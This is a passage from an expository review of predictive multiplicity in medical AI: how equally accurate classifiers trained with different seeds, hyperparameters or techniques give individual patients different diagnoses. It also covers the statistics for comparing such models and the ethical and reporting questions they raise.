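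The best EfficientNetB2 model made 11 errors on the 156 images, a rate of 7.1%. Its true error rate over all future images could be higher or lower. Lockfisch and colleagues put limits on it with a *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which is calculated directly from the probability of each possible number of errors. The upper limit, 12.3%, is the true error rate at which a model would make 11 or fewer errors on 156 images only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit, 3.6%, is the rate at which it would make 11 or more only 2.5% of the time.

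A second model with 27 errors has an interval that starts at 11.7%, so the two intervals overlap and the method treats the models as indistinguishable. The intervals separate only when the second model makes about 28 errors, or 17.9%. A developer who picked the first model over the second would be relying on a difference of 16 images. By this criterion, only two of the 1,000 models in the main experiment were distinguishable from the best in their group, and both were ConvNeXt models for abdominal CT. Performance on the validation images was also a poor guide to performance on the test images.

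The criterion is conservative, so it sometimes misses a real difference. If the two models had the same true error rate, the first must have been lucky on these images and the second unlucky. Each interval allows for that much luck separately, but the two together are less likely than either alone. An ordinary two-proportion test compares the rates directly and would detect a difference between 11 errors and about 22.

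Neither method accounts for the fact that both models classified the same images, but *McNemar's test* does. It uses only the images that one model got right and the other got wrong, and tests whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. The same two error counts can therefore be strong or weak evidence of a difference, depending on how many errors the models share. For example, one model might make 11 errors and the other 22. If the second model made all of the first one's errors and 11 more, all 11 disagreements favour the first model, and chance would produce such a one-sided split about once in 1,000 times. If the models had no errors in common, the disagreements split 22 to 11, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

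This sharper test gives less dramatic results. On the breast test images, between 41% and 92% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best one, depending on the design. For ConvNeXt on abdominal CT, with 8,825 test images, only 12% were. So some models in these groups of 50 are worse than others, and "equally valid" is too generous a description of the whole group. But every combination had at least one other model that was indistinguishable from the best. The comparison also favours the best model, because the top result out of 50 is probably partly luck.

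Developers who train a model only once never see this disagreement. *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* trained each version of its network with one seed, and acknowledges that its result is only one of those the procedure could produce. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a study of leukaemia detection, trained its deep models with three seeds and reported the average performance and its spread. Its counts of each type of error come from seed 42 alone, so it shows how much the scores varied between seeds but not how much the predictions for individual patients changed.

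### Measuring agreement on one patient

To describe a single image, Lockfisch and colleagues calculate the probability that two models picked at random agree on it. If M models classify the image and n_c of them choose diagnosis c, then

agreement = [sum over diagnoses of n_c × (n_c − 1)] / [M × (M − 1)]

Suppose 30 of 50 models classify the woman's lump as malignant and 20 as benign. The agreement is (30 × 29 + 20 × 19) / (50 × 49) = 0.51. That sounds moderate, but with two possible diagnoses 50 models cannot do much worse. Even a 25–25 split gives 0.49. Lockfisch and colleagues therefore rescale the figure so that the most even split counts as 0 and unanimity as 1:

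adjusted agreement = (0.51 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.04

Her result depends on the choice of model almost as much as it could. If 49 of the 50 models had agreed, the adjusted agreement would be 0.92.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists other measures for one case. *Discrepancy* is the share of models that contradict a reference model, so it is 40% for this woman if the clinic uses one of the 30. It is the same quantity as the classification instability index in the bootstrap, except that the alternative models arise differently. The *prediction range* is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities. It can be large when every model gives the same diagnosis, and it can be small when the models disagree if all their probabilities lie close to the threshold.

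A clinic that has several models can use their disagreement as a warning. Lockfisch and colleagues tested ensembles of two, five and ten models that give a diagnosis only when all members agree and otherwise leave the image to a person. When 30 of the 50 models give one diagnosis for an image and 20 give another, two randomly chosen models agree about half the time, five about 7% of the time, and ten about 0.3% of the time. The larger ensembles therefore withhold nearly all the diagnoses that would depend on which model the clinic has.

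The ensembles gave fewer answers, but those answers were more often correct and, for most combinations of design and dataset, more stable. On chest X-rays, a second EfficientNetB2 model confirmed 97.3% of the first model's answers, while a second ensemble of ten confirmed 98.5% of the first ensemble's. On breast ultrasound, the share confirmed fell for two of the four designs, including EfficientNetB2, where it went from 89.4% to 87.0%. An answer counted as confirmed only if the second ensemble also gave one, so the fall may reflect missing answers rather than conflicting ones. Either way, the method worked least well on breast ultrasound, the smallest dataset.

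### What the models get wrong together

Models can all agree and still be wrong. In theory, two models from a well-calibrated group should disagree about as often as each is wrong on average. The breast models came close to this. The EfficientNetB2 models were wrong on 11.5% of images on average, and two of them disagreed on 10.6%.

On chest X-rays, by contrast, two EfficientNet models disagreed on only about 3% of yes-or-no findings, though each was wrong on about 17%. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong, so each must have been wrong alone on about 1.5% of findings. Both were wrong on about 15.5%, which means that each model shared roughly nine in ten of its errors with the other.

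Training more models with different random seeds would not expose errors caused by faulty labels or by a misleading feature that all the models use, because every model learns from the same images and labels. For a clinician, disagreement between models is good evidence that a diagnosis is shaky, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is correct, because it shows mainly that the diagnosis does not depend on the seed.

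### Equal in one hospital, unequal in the next

Models that perform equally well on familiar data can also respond differently when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models on the records of 703,782 American veterans to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They used three variants of a recurrent network, which processes events in sequence, and trained each variant with five random seeds. The models scored similarly on ordinary test data, between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale adjusted for how rare the injury is.

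The researchers then shifted the time of day of every entry in the test data and removed blood tests that are not needed to diagnose kidney injury. Entry times and these extra tests both depend on a hospital's routine. Performance fell and varied more between models. The changes reversed different numbers of decisions in two models that differed only in their random seed, mostly for different patients or at different moments. One model relied on the hospital's schedule much more than the other, which the original test had not shown.

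D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging such models does not guarantee better performance in a new setting, because some of the models rely on information they should ignore. A developer who knows what that information is can do better by leaving it out. When D'Amour and colleagues trained a model without the time of day, it predicted just as well on the ordinary test data.

Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, studied the use of models to make a monthly list of patients for a care manager to call. They trained each model ten times on Stanford health records covering about 1.6 million people. For every type of hospital admission they studied, the lists from repeated runs of the neural networks overlapped less than those from logistic regression, and the overlap was smallest when the list was short.

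The diabetes model was developed on five million monthly predictions, but the data included only 701 of the admissions it was meant to predict, so even a huge dataset can be a small sample. Two networks ranked roughly 79% of patient pairs in the same order, compared with about 95% for two regressions. Chance also affected the makeup of the highest-risk group. In the model for all emergency admissions, the share of women among the 30 patients at highest risk varied by ten percentage points between runs, and by five when Lopez-Martinez and colleagues averaged ten networks at a time.

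### Radiologists disagree too

Disagreement between models should be compared with disagreement among the radiologists they would replace. Zech and colleagues cite a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which radiologists disagreed with a colleague's reading of an abdominal CT scan 30% of the time, and with their own earlier reading 25% of the time. Two breast classifiers that differ on 11% of images have a low rate of disagreement by comparison.

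The percentages are not directly comparable, because a CT report covers many organs and so contains more to disagree about than the breast classifier's choice between two labels. The comparison still shows that perfect consistency is the wrong standard, and that a model could make care more consistent than it is now.

But disagreement between models is harder for a patient to discover than disagreement between radiologists. A woman who doubts one radiologist can ask another, who may notice something and explain it. She usually cannot consult the other 49 models, because the developers never trained them. A finished model also returns the same score every time it processes the same image file, so it looks more consistent to the clinic than any radiologist, even though its answer for this woman may have depended on a random number used in training months earlier. That random number then affects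 every later patient with a similar image, whereas a radiologist who reads poorly one afternoon affects only the patients seen that day.

### Training that repeats exactly

Another reply is that developers can remove the random numbers if they are the problem. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (Shkolnikov, 2026) removes three sources of randomness for a network that classifies heart rhythms from electrocardiograms.

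- For the random starting weights, Shkolnikov substituted fixed mathematical patterns such as cosine waves.
- A formula calculated from the recordings themselves set the order of the training data.
- Graphics processors add numbers in whatever order they finish computing them, which changes the rounding. Shkolnikov replaced these operations with versions that always add in the same order.

Two training runs on the same hardware then produced weights that were identical to the last bit. This goes further than the usual practice of fixing the seed, which makes a run repeatable but leaves the result dependent on an arbitrary choice of seed.

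Over 20 random seeds, the conventional version of the network varied by 4.1 percentage points in its average AUC across 12 rhythms. For one abnormal rhythm with 14 cases in the test set, the AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. Fixing the starting patterns while keeping the data order random cut that range from 20 points to 11.5. Fixing the order as well lowered the average AUC in three-way cross-validation from 0.955 to 0.941, though three test groups are too few to measure the loss well.

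Exact repetition lets an inspector confirm that a given dataset and program produced the model in the clinic, and it lets a developer who changes one setting attribute any change in the results to that setting. It does much less to reduce the uncertainty that comes from training on few patients. In the heart data, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.005 when only the order changed and 0.012 when the groups of patients used for training and testing changed. On a low-resolution version of the BUSI images, with the same 546 images used for training, fixed starting patterns did not reduce the variation: the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.032, compared with 0.030 for random weights.

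The remaining choices are still arbitrary even when training is repeatable. Shkolnikov tried cosine waves and three other patterns. On a set of retinal photographs with 400 training images, one fixed-order run with each pattern gave AUCs of 0.701, 0.711, 0.717 and 0.755. None of these runs depends on a seed, so a developer who had tried only one pattern would see the same result each time and might mistake that for certainty. Yet another pattern, no less justified, would have given some patients a different grade. On the heart data, Shkolnikov found no significant difference in average performance between the patterns, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one there.

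Some researchers regard variation between runs as harmless. Shkolnikov discusses Jordan's proof that it is unavoidable in well-calibrated groups of models, and Jordan's argument that it does no damage because performance over the whole population stays the same. Shkolnikov accepts the proof but objects that performance on rare conditions can differ greatly from run to run. The variation also shows which patients' diagnoses remain uncertain given the data. A developer who trains only one repeatable model can't see this uncertainty, even though it is still there. Repeating the fixed procedure with several patterns or orders would make it visible again.

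### Does an arbitrary diagnosis wrong the patient?

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a loan applicant who has grounds to question a model's rejection because an equally accurate model would have approved the application. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that this complaint is usually weaker than it looks.

They think the most plausible meaning of "arbitrary" is that a decision procedure serves the decision-maker's own goals badly. Two other meanings, unpredictable and bound by no rule, don't fit an algorithm, which is a rule and applies in the same way to everyone. A lender who turns away reliable borrowers loses money, but the lender has no duty to borrowers to make money efficiently, so a badly chosen procedure does not in itself wrong the people it rejects. If the lender's model is as good overall as any alternative,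 it is not arbitrary in this sense.

Creel and Hellman allow two kinds of exception. The first is scale. When many lenders use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, they may all wrongly reject the same applicant. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. The second arises when "other rights make nonarbitrariness relevant", for example in criminal justice.

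Medicine seems a strong candidate for the second exception. Lockfisch and colleagues, who cite this argument, reply that patients are entitled to informed consent and to consistent, evidence-based treatment, but they leave open how far those rights extend. Unlike a lender, a clinician also has a duty to act in the patient's interest. Creel and Hellman consider duties of this kind and point out that when someone breaches one, the wrong lies in neglecting the person's interests, and arbitrariness does not add to it.

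The breast clinic does not neglect the woman's interests by using one of 50 equally good models if it has no way of telling them apart and nothing better to offer, since her chances were the same with any of them. But if it could, with reasonable effort, have trained ten models, seen that they disagreed about her image, and asked a radiologist to look again, then by relying on a single model it ignored information that bears on her care. On this view, the wrong would be the same even if the single model had come from a perfectly repeatable procedure.

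Many breast-ultrasound models are trained on the same few public datasets, so a woman who takes her image to a second hospital may get the same wrong result. For hiring and lending, Creel and Hellman propose picking at random among equally good models for each decision, so that the same model does not reject an applicant everywhere. This spreads opportunities fairly, but it suits diagnosis less well. A job applicant needs only one employer to say yes, whereas a woman with cancer gains little from choosing one model at random when the models' disagreement could have led to a biopsy.

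## How are hyperparameters chosen, and what do untested choices hide?

Developers who train the breast classifier 50 times with different seeds still use the same learning rate, network design and stopping rule each time. Another team would have chosen some of these differently, and no one can tell from the finished model what the woman's 0.80 would then have been.

### From architecture to threshold

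The first choice is the architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of the layers. Clinical teams mostly take a well-known design from earlier work, according to Renard, Guedria and colleagues in *Variability and reproducibility in deep learning for medical image segmentation* (2020). A bad learning rate can ruin a model. In *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025), some very low rates produced a tissue classifier that found at most 1.5% of the positive images. The batch size often depends on the graphics card's memory.

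*Augmentation* adds altered copies of the training images, such as rotated or blurred ones. The suitable alterations depend on the type of scan. For example, turning a breast ultrasound upside down would put the dark shadow above the lump, where it never appears in practice. *Dropout* switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step so that the network does not rely on a few of them. Training can stop after a fixed number of passes or when the validation loss stops falling. The last choice is the threshold, which is 0.30 at this clinic.

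In *Hyperparameter selection for dataset‐constrained semantic segmentation*, Boyd, Brown and colleagues (2024) give an unusually full account of hyperparameter choices. They trained networks to outline the liver and bones on CT scans from a public collection of 20 patients.

| Choice | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Four-layer U-Net | Standard design for outlining organs |
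| Learning rate | 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01 | Systematic search |
| Batch size | 16 or 32 image patches | Hardware limits |
| Augmentation | On or off | Systematic search, with default strengths |
| Dropout rate | 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 | Systematic search |
| Stopping point | 10 passes | Short manual trial |

A few further settings brought the total to 658 combinations, which took 2,100 hours to train. Batch normalization, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, mattered most by several measures, while the dropout rate hardly affected the scores. Boyd and colleagues stress that this ranking applies only to their own model and data. The "effective dataset" of 13,160 patients they describe is the same 20 people counted 658 times, so the search added no information about anyone else.

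In 21 of the 23 papers that Renard and colleagues reviewed, the developers had set the hyperparameters by hand, and only one paper clearly explained a systematic search. More than half did not report the batch size. Developers still take many settings from software defaults. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* describes a network for outlining tumours that uses the default batch size, learning-rate schedule and augmentation of a framework called nnU-Net. Defaults that worked on earlier datasets are a sensible place to start, but using them alone does not show how much the results for these patients depend on those settings.

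### Twenty settings and fifty patients

Searching has its own problem when the validation set is small. Suppose the developers try 20 combinations of settings and score each on 50 validation patients. Suppose also that all 20 have a true accuracy of 80%. Each should get 40 patients right, but chance moves that number up or down with a standard deviation of

√(50 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 2.8 patients

The developers keep the setting with the highest score. If the scores vary independently, the chance that even the best setting makes at least j errors is the chance that one setting does so, raised to the power of 20. Adding these chances for every j from 1 to 50 gives the winner's expected number of errors:

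P(at least 1 error)²⁰ + P(at least 2 errors)²⁰ + … + P(50 errors)²⁰ ≈ 5.05

The best-scoring setting therefore gets about 45 of the 50 validation patients right, or 90%, but will get 80% right in the clinic. With 100 settings, the expected best score rises to 93%. With 20 settings and 500 validation patients, it is about 83%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because all the settings are tested on the same patients and share some of their errors. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 settings tested on 50 patients would score about 87%.

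In this example the search distorts only the accuracy estimate, since every setting is equally accurate, but the choice of setting still matters to individual patients. Two settings that each misdiagnose 20% of patients can disagree on as many as 40%, so a lucky score on 50 people may determine a later patient's diagnosis. When settings differ in accuracy, the search can also pick the worse one by chance. With 50 patients and independent errors, a setting with a true accuracy of 80% scores higher than one with 84% about a quarter of the time.

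*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) measured how often this happens in real searches. A search *overtunes* when it replaces its best setting so far with one that scores better in validation but does worse on new cases. Schneider and colleagues divide the performance lost by the largest improvement the search had achieved. If the error on new cases starts at 20%, falls to 15% and ends at 17%, the search has lost two of the five percentage points it gained, a ratio of 0.4.

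About 60% of the reanalysed searches lost nothing. About 10% lost more than they had gained and ended with a worse setting than the one they started from. These shares exclude the 38.5% of searches in which tuning improved test performance by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A closer analysis of 14,400 searches compared datasets of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 cases. The odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 cases as with 500. The odds were also more than three times as high for a small neural network as for a penalised linear model. *Cross-validation* also helped. It divides the patients into groups, often five, and uses each group once for validation while training on the rest. Repeating this process five times with different groups reduced the odds by almost 40% compared with a single split.

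Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, similarly found that for chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, cross-validation scores predicted later test performance better than scores from a single split. The advantage was largest in the smallest samples.

A search can draw a new split of the patients for each setting, so that no setting benefits from one lucky group, but the effects are mixed. Buturović found that this usually made the validation score a worse guide to test performance. Schneider and colleagues also found that it widened the gap between validation and test scores when each setting was scored by AUC on a single split, but those searches ended with better settings. A search can therefore find good settings while its validation score misrepresents how well they perform.

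Gains from tuning may also disappear at another hospital. *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis* (2025) compared tuned and untuned classifiers on 31 external test tasks. Improvement on internal validation data explained only 4% of the variation in improvement on external data.

### Nested cross-validation

Developers can correct the optimistic score by keeping some patients out of the whole search and then repeating the search with other patients left out. This is *nested cross-validation*. For the breast classifier, with one image per woman, it could work like this:

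1. Divide the 500 women into five groups of 100 and set one group aside.
2. Divide the other 400 into five groups of 80. Train each of the 20 settings five times, leaving out a different group each time, and average its validation scores.
3. Train a new model on all 400 women with the winning setting.
4. Score this model on the 100 women set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with each of the other groups set aside, and average the five scores.

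This takes 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 training runs. Boyd and colleagues report 20 minutes for one of their runs, and at that rate 505 runs would take a week.

If all 20 settings have a true accuracy of 80%, the average in step 5 should be close to 80%, because a setting that was lucky with the inner groups has no advantage on the women set aside. The average describes the whole procedure, including the search. The five rounds may choose five different settings, which suggests that the data do not clearly favour any of them. The clinic's model comes from a final search on all 500 women, so none are left to test that model directly.

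In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, ordinary cross-validation gave overly optimistic estimates, especially in small samples, while nested cross-validation removed the bias. Selecting input features outside the inner loop biased the estimates more than tuning hyperparameters outside it. If developers use all their patients to pick the ten most promising image features before cross-validating, the test patients have already influenced the model. Stopping rules can cause the same problem. Del Pup and Atzori (2024) note in *Toward improving reproducibility in neuroimaging deep learning studies* that many studies use their validation patients to decide when to stop training, which makes results on those patients unreliable.

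Nested cross-validation cannot correct the mistake of splitting data by image instead of by patient. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent cases if the model is meant for new people. Nested cross-validation also doesn't make the sample any larger. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) found that its confidence intervals were variable and too wide in small samples.

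Some researchers consider nested cross-validation unnecessary. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared 12 algorithms on 115 datasets and found that ordinary cross-validation generally led to an algorithm of practically the same quality. Their conclusion is about choosing an algorithm, and they accept that the chosen algorithm's score is biased. They also assume relatively few hyperparameters, which is rarely true of deep networks.

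### How far can tuning change the predictions?

Cavus, Woźnica and Biecek (2025), in *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity*, looked at the individual predictions behind the scores. They tested six methods, none of them deep networks, on 21 datasets with at least 1,000 cases and between 6 and 121 variables. They trained each method with its default settings and then with many others, about 500,000 in total for most methods.

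They measured *discrepancy* as the largest share of cases that any other setting classified differently from the default. They also recorded the largest gain in the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. The table gives averages across the datasets.

| Method | Largest share of classifications changed | Largest gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 61.5% | 0.027 |
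| Support vector machine | 22.9% | 0.010 |
| Random forest | 21.0% | 0.012 |
| Elastic net (penalised regression) | 20.2% | 0.073 |
| Decision tree | 13.9% | 0.011 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.4% | 0.010 |

The 61.5% overstates the risk to patients because it is measured at the most deviant setting, even if that setting predicts poorly. For gradient boosting, most of the discrepancy came from a penalty that Cavus and colleagues raised as high as 1,024, although performance fell once it exceeded 1. Any developer would discard such a model after seeing its validation score. Cavus and colleagues conclude that improving performance reduces consistency, but the table doesn't establish this because its two columns may describe different settings.

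Cavus and colleagues' comparison of models with the same F1 score is better evidence. On several datasets, models with the same score differed considerably in how many of the default model's classifications they changed. They chose those datasets because the effect was visible there, so the comparison shows that the effect exists but not how common it is.

### Five risks for one patient

The choice of technique can matter more than any single setting. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared five techniques on 6,087 people with leg symptoms that suggested a blood clot in a deep vein (deep vein thrombosis). Ultrasound confirmed a clot in 1,146 of them (19%). Every model used the same six predictors: age, sex, active cancer, a previous thrombosis, the result of a D-dimer blood test, and whether another diagnosis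 was at least as likely. The usual minimum for a regression with these predictors was 266 patients, so the sample was large.

The techniques were ordinary logistic regression, ridge regression (which penalises large weights), a random forest, a support vector machine (which finds the boundary that best separates the two groups) and a neural network with one hidden layer. The threshold for suspecting a clot was a risk of 2%.

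| Technique | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Risk for patient 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.011 |
| Ridge regression | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.028 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.012 |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

Patient 195 is above the 2% threshold in two models, ridge regression and the support vector machine, and below it in three. A doctor can learn nothing from the two positive results, because those two models put every patient above 2%. Logistic regression gives patient 1142 a risk of 36% and the random forest gives 3%, but both are above the threshold.

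Logistic regression and the neural network have the same AUC but would lead to very different care. Regression would miss about 23 of the 1,146 clots and flag about 3,400 people without a clot. The network would miss about 206 clots and flag about 1,200 people without a clot.

These two models are not equally good at the threshold, though. About 5% of the patients whose risk the network estimated at below 2% had a clot, so some of those estimates were too low. Yusufujiang and colleagues judged the network's calibration to be good overall, but developers could have found this fault by checking calibration among the patients below the threshold.

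Yusufujiang and colleagues tested all five models on the same patients they had used to develop them. This makes the models, especially flexible ones, look better than they are, so the table cannot show which technique would do best on new patients. But it shows that the choice of technique alone can change one patient's estimated risk from 0.00 to 0.10. Yusufujiang and colleagues also cite a study of cardiovascular disease in which neural networks estimated risks between 2.4% and 7.2% for people whose risk was about 10% on QRISK3, an established score.

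### Arbitrary, conventional and justified choices

A choice is arbitrary if the developers had no reason to prefer it to the alternatives, such as using random seed 17 instead of 18. A conventional choice, such as using a U-Net to outline organs, is supported by some evidence, but that evidence comes from other people's data. Other choices have a reason that no search could supply. Yusufujiang and colleagues set the threshold at 2% because a missed clot can travel to the lungs and kill, so finding one clot is worth examining many healthy people. Tuning that threshold for the highest accuracy would give a missed clot and a needless scan equal weight.

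A *sensitivity analysis* can justify a conventional or arbitrary choice after the fact. The developers change the setting within a plausible range and check whether the results change. For the breast classifier, they might halve and double the learning rate and compare each woman's scores. If this woman gets 0.76, 0.80 and 0.83, her referral does not depend on the learning rate. If a rate that does equally well in validation gives her 0.24, her referral does depend on it, and the developers should report this or average the models. They need to train the model with several seeds at each rate, or they could mistake chance variation in training for an effect of the learning rate.

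Boyd and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis using scores averaged over many pixels and patients. They found that dropout hardly changed these averages, but it may still have changed the results for particular patients. The averages also hid errors in individual images. Most pixels in these scans are background, so one network classified 96.8% of pixels correctly even though it missed much of the liver and most of the ribs in one image.

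Nobody can test every combination of hyperparameters. Seven choices with three options each give 2,187 combinations, which would take about a month of computing at 20 minutes per run. Yusufujiang and colleagues prefer to choose one type of model that suits a medical task's clinical purpose rather than fitting several types for every task. A small team could reasonably test the few settings most likely to matter and list the rest as untested.

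### What do authors report?

TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, requires authors to describe all model-building steps and tuning procedures, according to *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*. It also covers sample size and how stable the model's performance is. PROBAST+AI is a tool for assessing the quality, risk of bias and applicability of published models. The neuroimaging checklist by Del Pup and Atzori is more specific about training. Ten of its 30 items concern hyperparameters, including the batch size, learning rate, stopping criteria, random seed and search method.

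Audits find that many papers omit hyperparameters. In *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies*, which covers neural networks for cancer diagnosis, 61% of 179 studies reported the learning rate and 52% reported the batch size. *Reproducibility of artificial intelligence models in computed tomography of the head* found that only 31% of papers on convolutional networks, the usual type for images, reported the minimum set of hyperparameters.

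More recent reviews disagree. *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prognosis of leprosy, leishmaniasis, and schistosomiasis* found that 53.6% of studies used a structured search to choose hyperparameters, 23.2% used manual adjustment, and 15.9% did not report their method. *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* judged that the studies it reviewed had documented tuning well. The reviews cover different diseases and methods, so they do not show whether reporting is improving.

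Authors report their choices more often than they report tests of those choices. In *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues (2025) found a robustness or sensitivity analysis in 13.8% of 325 studies. Most of the 325 used hand-crafted image features rather than deep learning. None of the machine-learning studies in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* reported how stable its model's performance was.

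Del Pup and Atzori also encourage authors to publish the results of the whole hyperparameter search. Another team can repeat the training with only the winning learning rate, but they need the other results to know whether that rate beat two alternatives or two hundred, and so to judge how much of its validation score may have been luck.

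## Do a network's parameters mean anything, and does trust depend on it?

Developers can publish a network's trained weights along with its hyperparameters, but a doctor would learn almost nothing about breast cancer from reading thousands or millions of weights. In contrast, a doctor can compare the parameters of a logistic regression with existing medical knowledge.

### What a doctor can check in a regression

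Suppose the breast clinic's radiologists record whether each lump has a jagged margin, and the developers fit a logistic regression to that and a few other findings. The coefficient for the margin comes out at 1.10, with a standard error of 0.30. Taking the exponential turns it into an odds ratio:

odds ratio = e^1.10 ≈ 3.0

95% interval = e^(1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.30) ≈ 1.7 to 5.4

If two women differ only in the margin, the one with the jagged margin has three times the odds of cancer. For example, if the other woman's odds are 1:4 (a 20% risk), hers are 3:4 (43%). Radiologists know that cancers often have irregular margins, so a ratio of 3 is believable. If the ratio were 0.4, the developers would look for a coding mistake. In *Your evidence?*, Heinrichs and Eickhoff rank linear models among the most interpretable methods, because their output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and deep networks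 among the least.

The odds ratio has this meaning only under certain assumptions. The regression assumes the ratio is the same for every woman, young or old, unless the developers add a term that lets it vary. The interval is valid only if this form is correct and the developers chose the findings before looking at the data. The ratio also depends on what else is in the model. Suppose half the women have a dark shadow behind the lump, whatever their margin looks like, and the risks of cancer are as follows.

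| | Smooth margin | Jagged margin | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shadow | 10% | 25% | 3.0 |
| Shadow | 50% | 75% | 3.0 |
| All women | 30% | 50% | 2.3 |

The margin's odds ratio is 3.0 in a regression that includes the shadow and 2.3 in one fitted to the same women without it.

A coefficient doesn't show cause either. In one well-known set of pneumonia records, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A regression on those records could give asthma an odds ratio below 1, as if it were protective, though a doctor reading the coefficient would notice the problem.

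Finally, the coefficient has to be *identifiable*, meaning that different values lead to different predictions, so enough data could show which is right. The weights in the toy classifier where margin and shadow always occurred together were not identifiable, since any two that added up to 3 fitted equally well. Including a few women with only one of the two findings would have fixed this, but in a network the problem remains however many patients are added.

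### 3,628,800 versions of the same network

The sums that a network computes between its input and its output are its hidden units. Take a network with one layer of 10 hidden units. Each unit has its own incoming weights and passes its result on through an outgoing weight. If the developers swap units 3 and 7 together with all their weights, the final score is the sum of the same ten terms in a different order. The number of possible orders is

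10! = 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800

and every one of them gives every patient exactly the same probability. With a second layer of 10 units, there are about 13 trillion.

ReLU (rectified linear unit), an operation that replaces negative sums with zero, makes the number of equivalent settings infinite. Multiplying all the weights coming into a unit by 10 makes its output ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 cancels that increase. A unit that multiplies the margin by 2 and has an outgoing weight of 1.5 adds 3 to the score of a woman with a jagged margin. So does a unit with weights of 20 and 0.15, or of 0.002 and 1,500. A penalty on large weights, or a prior that favours small ones, would settle the scale but not the order of the units.

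This is a problem for intervals around single weights. Suppose the developers take a network with two hidden units and retrain it 200 times from random starting weights. Every run produces the same two units, one with a margin weight of 4 and the other with −2, but their order is random. The 95% interval for the margin weight then runs from −2 to 4 for both the first and the second unit. The average is about 1, a value that none of the networks has. A reader might conclude that the data leave the effect of a jagged margin uncertain, even though all 200 networks give the woman 0.80.

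The probability of cancer for a particular woman means the same thing in every retrained network. When retrained networks give her probabilities from 0.25 to 0.91, the spread can't come from reordering their units, because reordering doesn't change a network's predictions. Developers who want to know what remains uncertain after training on 500 images should therefore compare the networks' predictions rather than their parameters.

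Fine-tuning is a partial exception. All the runs start from the same pretrained weights, so units tend to keep the same positions across runs, and an interval for one weight at least describes the same unit. But the weight still has no clinical meaning. It typically multiplies one unit's output before it reaches another, and its effect on the diagnosis depends on thousands of other weights.

### Can a single unit have a meaning?

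A unit that responds to dark shadows still does so after the developers move it from third place to seventh. Its function can therefore be meaningful even though its position is arbitrary. That function can still be hard to describe, because some units respond to several unrelated things.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire treats the layers of ordinary hidden units as fairly tractable already, but expects researchers to need other tools for the rest of a large network. A concept can also be spread across several units. In image models, a rabbit takes up several dimensions of the network's activity, with the ears in one place and the face in another. It remains unclear what the units of a classifier trained on 500 breast images do. A developer who found a unit for shadows would know one thing the classifier responds to,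 but would still have to test how often its diagnoses are right.

### Explanations that change with the seed

Most explanation tools for medical images produce a heat map of the pixels that most affected the score, rather than interpreting the network's units. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, tested whether such explanations stay the same when a network is retrained. They fine-tuned the same pretrained network several times with different random seeds, using 77,483 chest X-rays labelled for oedema, a build-up of fluid. Accuracy stayed close to 76%.

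They then used a method called SHAP, which gives every pixel a share of the credit for the output, and trained a simple classifier to guess which of two networks an explanation came from. If it guesses correctly in a share M of cases, then

consistency = 1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|

averaged over the pairs of networks. A consistency of 1 means that the classifier does no better than a coin toss, and 0 means that it is always right. The oedema networks scored 0.33, so the classifier could tell their explanations apart about 83% of the time. Integrated Gradients, a different explanation method, gave 0.17. Combining three networks by vote hardly helped, at 0.34.

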